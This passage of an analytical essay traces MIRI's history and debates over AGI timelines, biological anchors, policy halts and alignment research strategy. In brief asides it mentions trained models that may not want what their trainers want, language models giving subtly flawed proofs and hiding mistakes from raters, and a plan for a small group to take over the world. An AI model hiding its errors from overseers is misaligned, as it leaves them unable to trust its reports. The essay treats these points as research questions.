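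That can be reasonable, because someone who can predict that next year's estimate will be earlier should use the earlier estimate now. But a steady drift in one direction can also come from social pressure, and then the person should resist it.

Taylor disagreed about the date and said that people tried hard to change her mind. Someone in the community told her that if she doubted early AGI, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging whom to trust. She later added that Yudkowsky would strongly reject this way of arguing.

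She also recalled that research became much more secret. MIRI's researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because a colleague might then have to admit to having a secret project. They were supposed to go to an executive, who could introduce people with similar projects. This was before MIRI announced its privacy rule in November 2018.

She wrote that the plan was to create a single formal theory of values, decisions, knowledge and self-improvement. The theory was supposed to help "us" develop Friendly AI faster than the rest of the world combined could develop AGI, which according to the leaders was probably less than twenty years away. People explained this expected advantage partly by saying that they were "actually trying" and others were not.

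If she remembered correctly, people at MIRI saw theory as the way for a small group to win a race against a near date. MIRI's published case for theory did not depend on a near date or on a small group building the first AGI, but people may well have been bolder in conversation than in print. Even on her account, the near date was a reason to finish the theory quickly, and the older argument about safety could still have been the reason for having a theory at all.

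Taylor also described a "world-saving plan" that she associated with Nate Soares. A limited AI would design nanotechnology, people would use that nanotechnology to make a working copy of a human mind in a computer, and a small group including the copy could then take over the world.

Soares replied that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that he felt misunderstood. He had meant humanity by "we", and he recalled trying to explain this to her at the time. His best concrete idea then was a limited AGI that could safely design nanotechnology for a purpose such as copying a mind. He was not especially confident in it, and had written then that the point of a concrete plan was not to believe it would work. He had also regularly urged every team working on AGI to think about pivotal acts.

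Taylor answered that she had not meant that the plan was fixed or that the small group had to be MIRI, and she linked Soares's clarification from her memoir. The two therefore agree that he discussed such a plan, which a small group might carry out. MIRI's 2017 appeal, which describes a pivotal act without assigning it to MIRI, supports his account. Soares gave his corrections only as examples, so his silence about her other claims should not count as agreement.

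Sources from the time support other parts of the 2021 memoir. MIRI's 2017 statements confirm both the earlier dates and the move to private research. Taylor's 2019 essay already included her complaint about being discouraged from writing on timelines. Another member of the community agreed that something substantial had changed at MIRI in about 2017 and that something important had been lost, but still thought that fairly short timelines were justified.

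Outsiders cannot check the private conversations, especially where Taylor did not name the speaker. They cannot tell whether the remark about Yudkowsky was one person's clumsy argument or a common view, how many researchers shared Taylor's doubts and kept quiet, or whether the leaders' "less than twenty years" was a considered median or a figure of speech.

The memoir also describes Taylor's serious mental health problems in 2017, which she linked partly to this environment. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disputed her account of the causes, and she replied in *Occupational Infohazards* (Taylor, 2021). People who did not know those involved cannot settle that dispute, and it is not evidence about when AGI will arrive. Taylor wrote that she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university.

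## 2020 to 2024: language models and MIRI's move from research to policy

In June 2020, six months before MIRI gave up on its private engineering research, OpenAI released GPT-3, a neural network trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for any of these tasks. It had much the same design as GPT-2, but more than a hundred times as many adjustable numbers. Researchers had found that a language model's errors fall smoothly and predictably with more computing power and data.

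This changed the argument about when AGI would arrive. If AGI depended mainly on scale rather than on unpredictable insights, a forecaster could estimate how much computing power it needed and when somebody could afford it.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried this in a long draft report in 2020. She forecast "transformative AI" rather than AGI. In a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined it as software that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25.

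The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so Cotra used the brain, and the evolution that produced it, to make several estimates of the computing power needed to train a generally intelligent system. She called these estimates "biological anchors". One of the lowest was the amount of computation a single brain does while a person grows up. The highest was the amount done by every nervous system in the history of animal evolution. For the estimates in between, she considered how much computation it would take to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. This depends on whether the network can learn from tasks lasting seconds or only from much longer ones. She gave each estimate a weight and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were too low.

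She then projected how much companies would spend on training, how much computing a dollar would buy, and how far better algorithms would reduce the amount required. If training needs *R* operations, today's largest training run uses *C*, and the effective supply grows by a factor of *g* each year, the wait is log(*R*/*C*)/log(*g*) years. If AGI needs 10^35 operations, *C* is 10^23 (roughly GPT-3's figure), and *g* is 3.6, the wait from 2020 is about 22 years. Cotra's own date was later, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.

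According to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost an 80% chance by 2100. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* puts her median at 2040 on her most aggressive assumptions and 2090 on her most conservative ones.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough to transform the world, because it would soon lead to automating the rest of science. For example, ten years of remaining work would take one year if AI made research ten times as fast. She also thought such a system could learn mostly from short programming tasks, so training it would take less compute.

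### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with several generations of forecasters. It opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec had studied the retina to estimate that a brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to match that by then. They did so in 2008, but nobody knew how to build human-level AI with them.

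Yudkowsky argued that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at that level of knowledge. Forecasters can read only the first from a graph. Cotra had corrected one of Moravec's mistakes by counting the computing power needed to train a mind as well as to run it, but Yudkowsky thought she was still guessing at the third.

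He compared this with energy use. A brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy very differently. Yudkowsky argued that brains and AIs also use computation very differently, and that forecasters miss this only because they know so little about either.

He also expected researchers to find methods that needed less computing power. In 2007 the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, averaged 107 models, because nobody knew how to get much better results by training one enormous model. Anyone who extrapolated from those methods would not have predicted deep learning. Cotra had allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computing power needed for a given task halves every two to three years. Yudkowsky calculated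 that this implied a gain of only about fifty times since 2006. He did not believe that anyone could match the AI of 2021 by running 2006 methods on fifty times as much hardware.

He was reluctant to name a particular year, which he called "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and worried about the effect on people's mental health, but he admitted that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". He had also given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously, according to Alexander's essay.

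One character in the dialogue argues that anyone unsure of a short timeline should move towards a longer and broader one. Yudkowsky replies that uncertainty does not automatically favour late dates. An extremely broad forecast with a median of 50,000 years still gives about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which is a very confident claim.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still defended it. He argued that her estimate gives a rough latest date, because if her expensive route would work, discovering a cheaper one could only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky had already questioned whether the expensive route would work, suspecting that a network of GPT's exact design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, however large it became.

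Alexander returned to the forecast in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He reported that Cotra had expected the effective supply of computing to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but Epoch AI's data put the factor at 10.7. Most of the error came from algorithms. Cotra had assumed their efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.3 a year, but it had roughly tripled each year. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition and then assumed slower progress than the study found. She had said she had researched this part of her model least.

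In the simplified calculation above, raising *g* from 3.6 to 10.7 cuts the wait from 22 years to under twelve. A hundredfold mistake about the size of the requirement moves the date by less than four years. Yudkowsky's electricity argument was about the requirement, but the growth rate caused more of the forecast's error.

He was right that 2050 looked too late and that growth in knowledge was hard to graph. But most of the progress has come from the kind of AI he doubted, large networks trained by gradient descent, and no entirely new approach has replaced them. He had also given "mixture of experts", a way of dividing a network into specialised parts, as an example of a more efficient technique. He said he did not expect it to go anywhere and would not have mentioned it if he had. Google's Gemini 2.5 models use it. His general claim that people would find more efficient methods has therefore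 been more accurate than his guesses about which ones.

### Gradual or sudden progress

In conversations that MIRI published in late 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed whether people can learn much about AGI from trends in technology. Yudkowsky compared AGI to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not. He doubted that studying the history of travel would have let anyone predict when that would happen.

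Cotra explained Christiano's view that the first versions of a technology are usually poor and have little effect. Aeroplanes, for example, transformed travel only after decades of investment. In his view, AI's equivalent of the first flight had already happened, perhaps with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that convinced many researchers of the value of deep learning, and the investment was under way. Carl Shulman added that single algorithms have rarely caused enormous jumps in computing, so expecting one just as AI began to speed up its own development meant assuming an extra, unlikely event.

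Gradual progress would favour Christiano's prosaic alignment, since lessons from one system would carry over to the next. It would also make trends in performance a reasonable guide to when AGI will come. If Yudkowsky is right, the lessons may not carry over, and people may get two years' warning or none. People can disagree about what to research and still agree about when AGI will come. One reader of Cotra's 2022 revision noticed that she and several people at MIRI gave similar median years for very different reasons.

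Cotra suggested that the two men bet on whether a set of performance measures would depart from their trends. Yudkowsky expected this to fail because each of them would say that any visible trend fit his own view. They later published forecasts on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of at least two. The result is modest evidence that progress can be faster than expected, but only weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive in a single jump.

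### From *AGI Ruin* to a call for a halt

By late 2021 Yudkowsky was writing that he did not "actually see a way out through hard work alone". In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gave more than forty reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. One was that training an AI to behave well does not ensure that it wants what its trainers want. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people still invented contraception.

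The essay also explained why time was short without giving a date for AGI. It repeated MIRI's argument that there would be no second attempt. Yudkowsky thought people could build a safe superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But they would not have it, and rivals would catch up with the leading developer too soon for anyone to wait for it.

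OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) notes that ChatGPT reportedly gained 100 million users within two months. MIRI had spent two decades preparing for an AGI that depended on new insights, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made some of its staff think it more plausible that companies could build a catastrophic AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced a strategy the institute had adopted during 2023. Its main aim was an international agreement to stop progress towards AI more intelligent than people until researchers understood it far better. If governments would not agree yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later. Public communication would support the policy work, and research would probably be a lower priority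 than either.

MIRI said it made the move because it had less hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time and more hope that governments might act. It had previously thought a halt so hard to arrange that even a slim chance of a technical solution looked better. But in March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and many readers took him seriously. That December, Bourgon attended a US Senate forum on AI where the majority leader began by asking participants for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy was "very unlikely to save us", but all the other plans it knew of looked worse.

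Unlike in 2013, MIRI itself linked the change in its work to the time remaining. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), it repeated that it had become increasingly pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time. Time was short both because MIRI expected AGI early and because theoretical progress was slow, and the slow progress had discouraged MIRI for longer. MIRI (2024) dates the first cuts to its alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, well before ChatGPT. The language models therefore did not start the retreat from research, but they and the public reaction to them help explain why MIRI turned to policy.

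The importance of computing power also made a halt more practical. Governments could hardly find every small group working on AGI in a basement, but they can find factories that make advanced chips and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. However, a limit on hardware weakens as algorithms improve. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement of three times a year, a permitted training run could achieve after ten years what would have taken about 59,000 times as much computing power at the start. A long halt would therefore have to restrict research on algorithms as well.

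Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, published her disagreement in a footnote to the announcement. She supported a short push on policy but thought MIRI's lasting advantage was research. She wanted more work on experiments and safety standards, aimed at government scientists and AI developers, and expected this to achieve more over the next one to three years than campaigning for substantial regulation.

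### Smarter people first

According to the announcement, Yudkowsky and Soares both think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would use the time gained by a halt to make people more intelligent, for example by uploading human minds into computers, and then leave alignment to those more intelligent people.

Part of MIRI's argument for enhancing people was that regulators would struggle to judge when it had become safe to resume building AGI. MIRI thought human enhancement carried much lower risks and that its success would be much easier to recognise. This reverses Yudkowsky's early judgement that uploading would come too late to matter, since a halt long enough to work would leave time for it.

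One reader of MIRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the field of uploading should start growing before a halt, so that trained researchers would be ready to use the time. This matters most if the halt is short or fragile, because an indefinite halt would leave enough time to build the field from nothing.

### The end of the agent foundations team

MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size through 2021 and 2022, without trying to expand it. MIRI (2024) announced in June that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. It explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in the time available. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus or hosting it as a separately funded group before deciding to part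 ways.

This is the clearest case in MIRI's history of shorter AGI timelines being a reason against theoretical work. MIRI had not concluded that the mathematics was wrong or that engineers had found a substitute for it.

Abram Demski wrote that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. The discussions that led to the decision to separate had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. Garrabrant, Demski and Sam Eisenstat later joined Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni on a new agent foundations team at an organisation called Resolution. Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team intends to continue in the spirit of the MIRI team and to recruit more researchers.

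A reader commenting on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter was puzzled that an organisation campaigning for a halt to AI development would stop supporting the research the extra time was for. Even if more intelligent people were going to finish the job, the reader thought, they would want as much earlier work as possible. This is a good point, because although MIRI did not expect the theory to be ready before AGI without a halt, a successful halt would allow more time for it. The better defence of the decision is that MIRI needed its money and its leaders' attention to make a halt happen at all.

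### MIRI's position since the change

The new strategy changed MIRI's purpose more than its size. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, after spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It hired writers and a technical governance team, which studies how governments could limit AI and check that others comply. MIRI also opposed the view that short timelines meant the United States should race to build superintelligence first. Rob Bensinger argued in 2024 that the country should instead lead an international alliance to halt the technology's development.

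In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That November, MIRI's governance team published a draft international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips, limit the size of training runs and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. The draft therefore covered improvements in algorithms as well as hardware. The team acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

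At the end of 2025, MIRI held its first public fundraiser in six years, asking for money to help prevent superintelligence from being built. Its founders had asked for money to build superintelligence 25 years earlier. Discussing the fundraiser around the new year, an employee, speaking personally, still counted the agent foundations research as a success. The employee thought the later engineering research had been the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.

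### Whether MIRI generalised from its own failure

One reader of the 2024 announcement thought that MIRI had drawn too broad a conclusion from too few attempts. By this reader's count, only ten to twenty people had developed original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared basic assumptions. A field can look hopeless because everyone in it has the wrong concepts. In the late nineteenth century, for example, physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until Einstein showed that they did not need it. The reader thought that somebody might solve alignment within ten years, and wanted more people to try unfamiliar ideas.

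MIRI partly anticipated this objection in its announcement. It judged that the whole field, not just its own researchers, had made too little progress, and that most other researchers were working on problems that avoided the central difficulty. It also thought any breakthrough would come from an unexpected direction. In the discussion, someone replying for MIRI said that some of its staff were much more optimistic than Soares. This person was still comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and would have been much less keen on government intervention without it.

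The answer does not fully meet the objection, because MIRI judged other people's work by its own idea of the central difficulty, which the reader doubted. But the reader's examples are also selective, since Einstein succeeded where others had failed, and people tend to forget the problems that stayed unsolved. The two sides also disagree less about time than the argument suggests. If alignment takes ten years and MIRI's median forecast of nine years is right, AGI is more likely than not to arrive first, so even someone who shares the reader's optimism about theory has reason to want a delay.

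## 2024 to 2026: whether to do theory when little time is thought to remain

MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024 because its leaders doubted that the theory would produce enough before AGI arrived. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had helped invent logical induction at MIRI, expected AGI to take much longer. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wanted to continue foundational work even if AGI was near. Other researchers planned to rely on existing tools, or on AI systems that would do the research.

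### How far apart the forecasts are

The AI Futures Project publishes the rationalist community's best-known early dates for AGI. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander credited Kokotajlo with "eerie accuracy" about the years from 2021 to 2025. Alexander is a collaborator who helped write *AI 2027*, and a good record over four years is only modest evidence about when AGI will arrive. The group's forecasts are also very broad. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence has run from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

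Some of the latest predicted dates for AGI also come from the community. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen (2023) put his median at about 2075. He meant an AI that changes the world as humanity has, by learning how to work things out and then using what it learns to make powerful things.

Two larger groups of forecasters come mostly from outside the community. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute also surveyed "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting other events. Metaculus is a forecasting website open to anyone, including members of the rationalist community. Its list of AGI questions showed the dates below in July 2026.

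| Forecaster | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would sooner lay off its human programmers than give up the AI | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a conversation test, two academic tests and a video game test | August 2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | The same as for Kokotajlo | mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes harder tests and can also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
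| Ord, 2026 | AI transforms the world | 2038 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same as for the superforecasters | 2050 |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | AI changes the world in the way humanity has | about 2075 |

The institute's two dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its median expert considered 80% likely. Someone who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%. The word "every" in the definition also makes the date later. Ord noted a similar problem with forecasts of when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs, because these forecasts depend heavily on how hard the last 1% are. People might keep some of those jobs for legal or personal reasons even if an AI could do them. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest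 its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### The case against confident short timelines

Benson-Tilsen expected AGI to take a long time because he thought it probably required several more ideas as important as gradient descent or probability, many of which could be found only in sequence. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument about Friendly AI in 2013. Benson-Tilsen applied it to AGI itself, so in his view the need for serial work would delay AGI as well as Friendly AI.

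Carl Shulman had argued that companies were increasing the computing power used for AI about four times as fast as they had for most of the field's history. If AGI needs some unknown amount of computing power, this faster growth gives them an unusually high chance of reaching that amount in any given year. Benson-Tilsen accepted this reasoning only if companies were increasing everything AGI needs. They had hired many more researchers, but he thought most of them were applying or varying existing ideas.

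He also rejected the view that AGI must be near because nobody could name an obstacle to it. Engineers have to know how to make a bridge hold weight; it is not enough that nothing prevents it from doing so.

Language models led him to move his dates somewhat earlier, but he thought people had drawn only one of the two conclusions they should. In his view, when a model does something impressive, people should conclude both that the model is more intelligent than they thought and that the task needed less intelligence than they thought.

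He gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within ten to fifteen years, and a 40–45% chance in the 45 years after that. He called these numbers little better than guesses, because he had almost no idea how much more understanding AGI required. But if he did not know how many ideas were missing, there might be very few, so he had little basis for putting the chance of AGI within ten to fifteen years as low as 3%.

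In July 2025, Benson-Tilsen debated AGI timelines with his former colleague Abram Demski in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (Benson-Tilsen and Demski, 2025). Demski defended a 60% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI that can do almost anything better than people. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by then at less than 4%.

Demski's main argument was that companies had twice changed how they trained language models, each time raising the limit on what the models could learn. A model that only predicts text can at best match what people write in large amounts. Training on people's ratings raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Since 2024 companies have also trained models on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Performance on these can go well beyond what any person could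 demonstrate.

Benson-Tilsen thought this still left out the most important ability. A child mostly works out alone what a chair is, then learns the word for it, while a language model gets the concept from human writing. Human writing leaves out most of the process of discovery. Mathematicians publish their proofs, but not the hundreds of half-formed ideas they tried and dropped, so a model has little chance to learn how they found the proofs.

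Demski replied that models were slightly creative. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thought the model was merely attaching a new name to something it had already learned.

They also disagreed about BabyLM, a contest to train language models on roughly as much language as a child encounters. Some entrants reached the level of GPT-2. Demski took this as evidence that language models' need for enormous amounts of text was not fundamental. Benson-Tilsen objected that the entrants' models were much worse than current ones, and Demski answered that the entrants had small budgets. The contest shows that language models can learn from far less text, but it doesn't show that they can form new concepts as people do.

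Another participant compared Demski's optimism about AI progress with careless optimism about safety, arguing that the optimist suggests a fix for each problem somebody names, but there will always be another that nobody has named. Demski answered that researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again, whereas the first flaw people miss in a superintelligence could kill them. A person can therefore expect trial and error to produce AGI and still want a theory before anyone builds it.

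When a reader asked for specific predictions, Benson-Tilsen had also said he would be surprised if an AI invented many mathematical concepts that mathematicians found interesting, did insightful science on its own, or matched current language models with 300 times less training data. But he disliked having to name such tests, because a system might pass one in a way that missed the point. Demski worried that this approach could treat whatever AI had not yet done as fundamental. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since the debate, so the best test of Benson-Tilsen's view is now whether they invent useful concepts as well as solve the problems people give them.

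Demski acknowledged that his forecast depended a lot on whom he had talked to recently. After he talked with Benson-Tilsen or Sam Eisenstat, his median estimate was that superintelligence was decades away. After he talked with Kokotajlo, it was less than ten years. This is a reason not to rely heavily on his 60%.

### A short median with a long tail

Demski's forecast leaves more time for theory than a reader might infer from the 60% figure alone. He thought rapid growth in spending on computing power was speeding up AI progress and could not continue past 2030 without something extreme happening. If superintelligence had not arrived by then, he expected it to be much less likely to arrive in any later year.

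Two people who agree on a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2030 can still differ almost tenfold on how likely a slow theory is to be ready in time. A twenty-year programme begun in 2025 would finish in 2045. If the chance of superintelligence after 2030 is 3% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, there is about a 25% chance that it will not have arrived by 2045. If the yearly chance instead stays as high as it was before 2030, that falls to under 3%.

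Wentworth similarly considered two possibilities. At the end of 2024, he thought the new reasoning models might be able to improve themselves within two or three years. He thought it more likely that people had exaggerated the models' importance, and that AGI was about ten years and one major discovery away. In that case, he expected investment in AI to collapse within a year or so. It had not collapsed by autumn 2026, which is some evidence for the shorter timeline.

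### Existing tools or better understanding

Many researchers who expect AGI soon work on methods that companies could use on their next models. In January 2025 Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, asked for detailed plans of this kind in *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). He took Kokotajlo's forecasts as his example of a short timeline. His own proposals assumed that alignment research would produce no major breakthroughs and that developers would have roughly the tools they already had. They aimed mainly to prevent the worst outcomes.

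This approach needs no new theory, so it can help even if AGI is two years away. Its weakness, which MIRI has long worried about, is that methods that work on today's systems may fail on much more capable ones. Hobbhahn's plan is easier to defend as a way to get through the next few years than as a complete solution.

Wentworth disagreed about how useful partial progress on theory was. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (Wentworth, 2023), he wrote that he would change his strategy substantially only if AGI was about 18 to 24 months away. He thought that assembling a practical system from the best available understanding would take less than a year, and he allowed extra time for mistakes. Until then, he expected even a small improvement in understanding to help more than the same effort spent on anything else.

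He compared the task to building a mile-high tower in 1600. Engineers would learn more, and finish sooner, by testing materials and working out how structures carry weight, then putting everything together near the end, than by building a series of taller and taller towers. The comparison works if researchers can find the equivalent of a theory of structures in time. If they can't, a builder who has practised on smaller towers will at least have something to offer.

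Wentworth's main subject is "natural abstraction", the idea that many different minds will form the same concepts because of how the world is. He uses a gas in a closed box as an example. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds, so after a short time only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict how the gas will behave. A person, an alien and a superintelligence would all have reason to use those three quantities.

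He formalizes this idea mathematically as "natural latents." A natural latent is a quantity that an observer can work out from any of several parts of a system. Once the observer knows it, studying one part reveals nothing more about another. The temperature of a gas in a box nearly meets this definition. A thermometer in either half will show it, and once an observer knows the temperature, studying one half reveals almost nothing more about the other.

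If people and AIs share concepts of this kind, researchers might find the AI's version of a human concept inside its neural network and direct the AI towards it. Wentworth thinks this would also help with older problems in agent foundations, such as the tiling problem, where a theory has to specify what counts as a copy of an agent when the new one differs in a few details.

In late 2023 and early 2024, he and his colleague David Lorell tried to apply the theory quickly. They spent three or four months on an image editor that would let users change natural features of a picture by altering the internal quantities of an image-generating network. The editor did not work well, and he judged the project a major mistake because they also learned little from it. By the end of 2024, he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, partly because he had given up hope that the wider field would soon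 settle on a shared approach.

Wentworth still did not change direction. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025), he planned to stay focused on foundations "until very late in the game" and described the search for the next major result as wide open. One reader thought he was making too little progress for his plan to succeed. The reader accused him of jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and of treating a particular tree and the concept "tree" as the same kind of thing. The reader also doubted that an AI would naturally share concepts such as love or humour, which may depend on how human minds work.

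The failed image editor supports the reader's concern about pace, though one hurried project cannot show that the theory is wrong. Wentworth's argument also depends on partial results being useful, and the editor was an early test of that. His best reply is that he expected to need much more theoretical work before anything succeeded in practice.

### Leaving the research to AI

A theory that would take people twenty years to develop might take AI systems far less time. If the systems can do alignment research before they become dangerous, the best plan might be to prepare them for that work and let them finish the theory.

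Wentworth accepted that this would probably be necessary if AGI came within a few years, but he argued in his 2023 plan that human understanding would limit how well it worked. He compared the people in charge to a client in a comedy sketch who orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. Hiring a better draughtsman doesn't help as long as the client doesn't know what to ask for.

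The client also has to judge the results. Suppose an AI proposes 100 results, of which ten are sound, and its human checkers accept 95% of the sound ones and catch 90% of the flawed ones. They will accept nine or ten sound results and nine flawed ones, so almost half of what they accept will be wrong.

| | Sound results accepted | Flawed results accepted | Share of accepted results that are sound |
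|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9.5 | 9 | 51% |
| AI produces twice as many sound results | 19 | 8 | 70% |
| Checkers catch 99% of flawed results | 9.5 | 0.9 | 91% |

In this example, better checking does more than a better AI to make the accepted results trustworthy, as Wentworth's argument implies. But the better AI also produces twice as many sound results, and researchers may prefer that if they can test each accepted result again.

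Demski's experience shows why checking could be difficult. When he asked language models to prove new theorems, they usually gave plausible proofs that contained a basic error, often circular reasoning. In his debate with Benson-Tilsen, he reported that newer versions still made these errors, but the errors were harder to spot. He suspected that training had pushed the models too far toward giving people what they asked for. Wentworth had a similar worry about training on human ratings, which can reward a model for hiding its mistakes from the raters.

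Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and software can now do much of this checking. If an AI writes its proof in a formal language, a proof checker will reject any step that doesn't follow, but it cannot check whether the theorem is about the right thing.

In one of Wentworth's examples, an engineer wants to stop a device from leaking a secret by radio, and ensures that the signal has zero correlation with the secret. An attacker may still learn something from the signal. For example, if the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the signal is the square of the secret, their correlation is zero, but the signal reveals whether the secret is 0. The engineer should have required zero mutual information, which means that the signal reveals nothing about the secret. An AI could correctly prove that the correlation is zero, and the device would still be insecure.

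An AI's success at one kind of alignment research may be weak evidence that it will succeed at another. An AI can try thousands of ways to improve a safety test's score, because it can see from the score which attempts worked. Companies already train models on tasks with this kind of feedback. Foundational theory is mostly about working out what to measure in the first place, so an AI that excels at the scored problems may still be of limited help with agent foundations.

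AI can also speed up only the parts of the work that it does. Wentworth wrote that he and Lorell could program a simple test of an idea in days, but that deciding what to try next took much longer. If programming takes 10% of their time, an AI that did it instantly would make them only 11% faster. An AI that could choose the next idea would help much more, but they would need to trust its choice.

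### Putting effort where it changes most

The value of preparing for AGI at a particular date depends on how likely that date is and on how much the preparation would improve the outcome if AGI came then, so a researcher should not simply plan for the most likely date. The table gives invented scores for how much one more year of work would help.

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Value of testing current models | Value of theory |
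|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 50% | 4 | 0 |
| In 5 to 15 years | 30% | 2 | 3 |
| Later | 20% | 1 | 10 |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Theory has a slightly higher average value than testing, although it is useless in the most likely case. But if its value in the last case is 8 instead of 10, its average falls to 2.5 and testing is better. Nobody can measure these values accurately enough to choose between two options this close.

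Benson-Tilsen's case for slow projects also depends on what everyone else is doing. In his 2023 essay, he argued that funders could share a completely correct forecast and still divide their money badly. If they all rank projects the same way and each pays only for the top ones, nobody pays for the rest.

Suppose five teams all choose testing because it scores 2.8 and theory scores 2.5. If the second team adds half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the five teams together score 6.4. Moving one team to theory raises the total to 8.3, even though everyone was right that testing was the better choice for a single team.

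Cotton-Barratt had used the same reasoning in 2015 to recommend more work on early AGI, because he expected few people to have worked on safety before it arrived. Benson-Tilsen recommended the opposite because he thought too many people were now preparing for AGI within ten years. The two recommendations are compatible if the balance of effort changed between 2015 and 2023.

One reader of Ord's 2026 essay, who gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, argued that most people should still prepare for early AGI. The reader thought early AGI would be more dangerous, and that people could plan for it more precisely because the world will have changed less by then. Work aimed at early AGI also usually remains useful if AGI comes late, but the reverse is often not true.

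Effort doesn't always achieve more when the danger is greater. Benson-Tilsen thought that nobody would solve alignment within five years, so a little extra work on it would make almost no difference if AGI came that soon. The same holds if the chance of success rises with effort along a common S-shaped curve. The curve's slope is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the current chance, so the same effort adds about five times as much at 50% as at 5%. Whether early dates deserve more effort therefore depends partly on how likely success would be if AGI came that early.

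Ord took a position between these two. He gave transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needed five years to have an effect would keep 80% of its expected value. He discounted slow projects further because safety work is scarcer now than it will be later. Even so, he guessed that in about half of cases, a person whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should stick with it.

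Another of his readers thought delaying AGI was a better option than either kind of research. If AGI is near, alignment is less likely to be finished in time, so a delay is more valuable. MIRI had used this argument for a halt. Benson-Tilsen also supported a ban on AGI, and wanted more work on increasing human intelligence. He thought that if solving alignment required more intelligent people, having them a year sooner would be worth almost as much as delaying AGI by a year.

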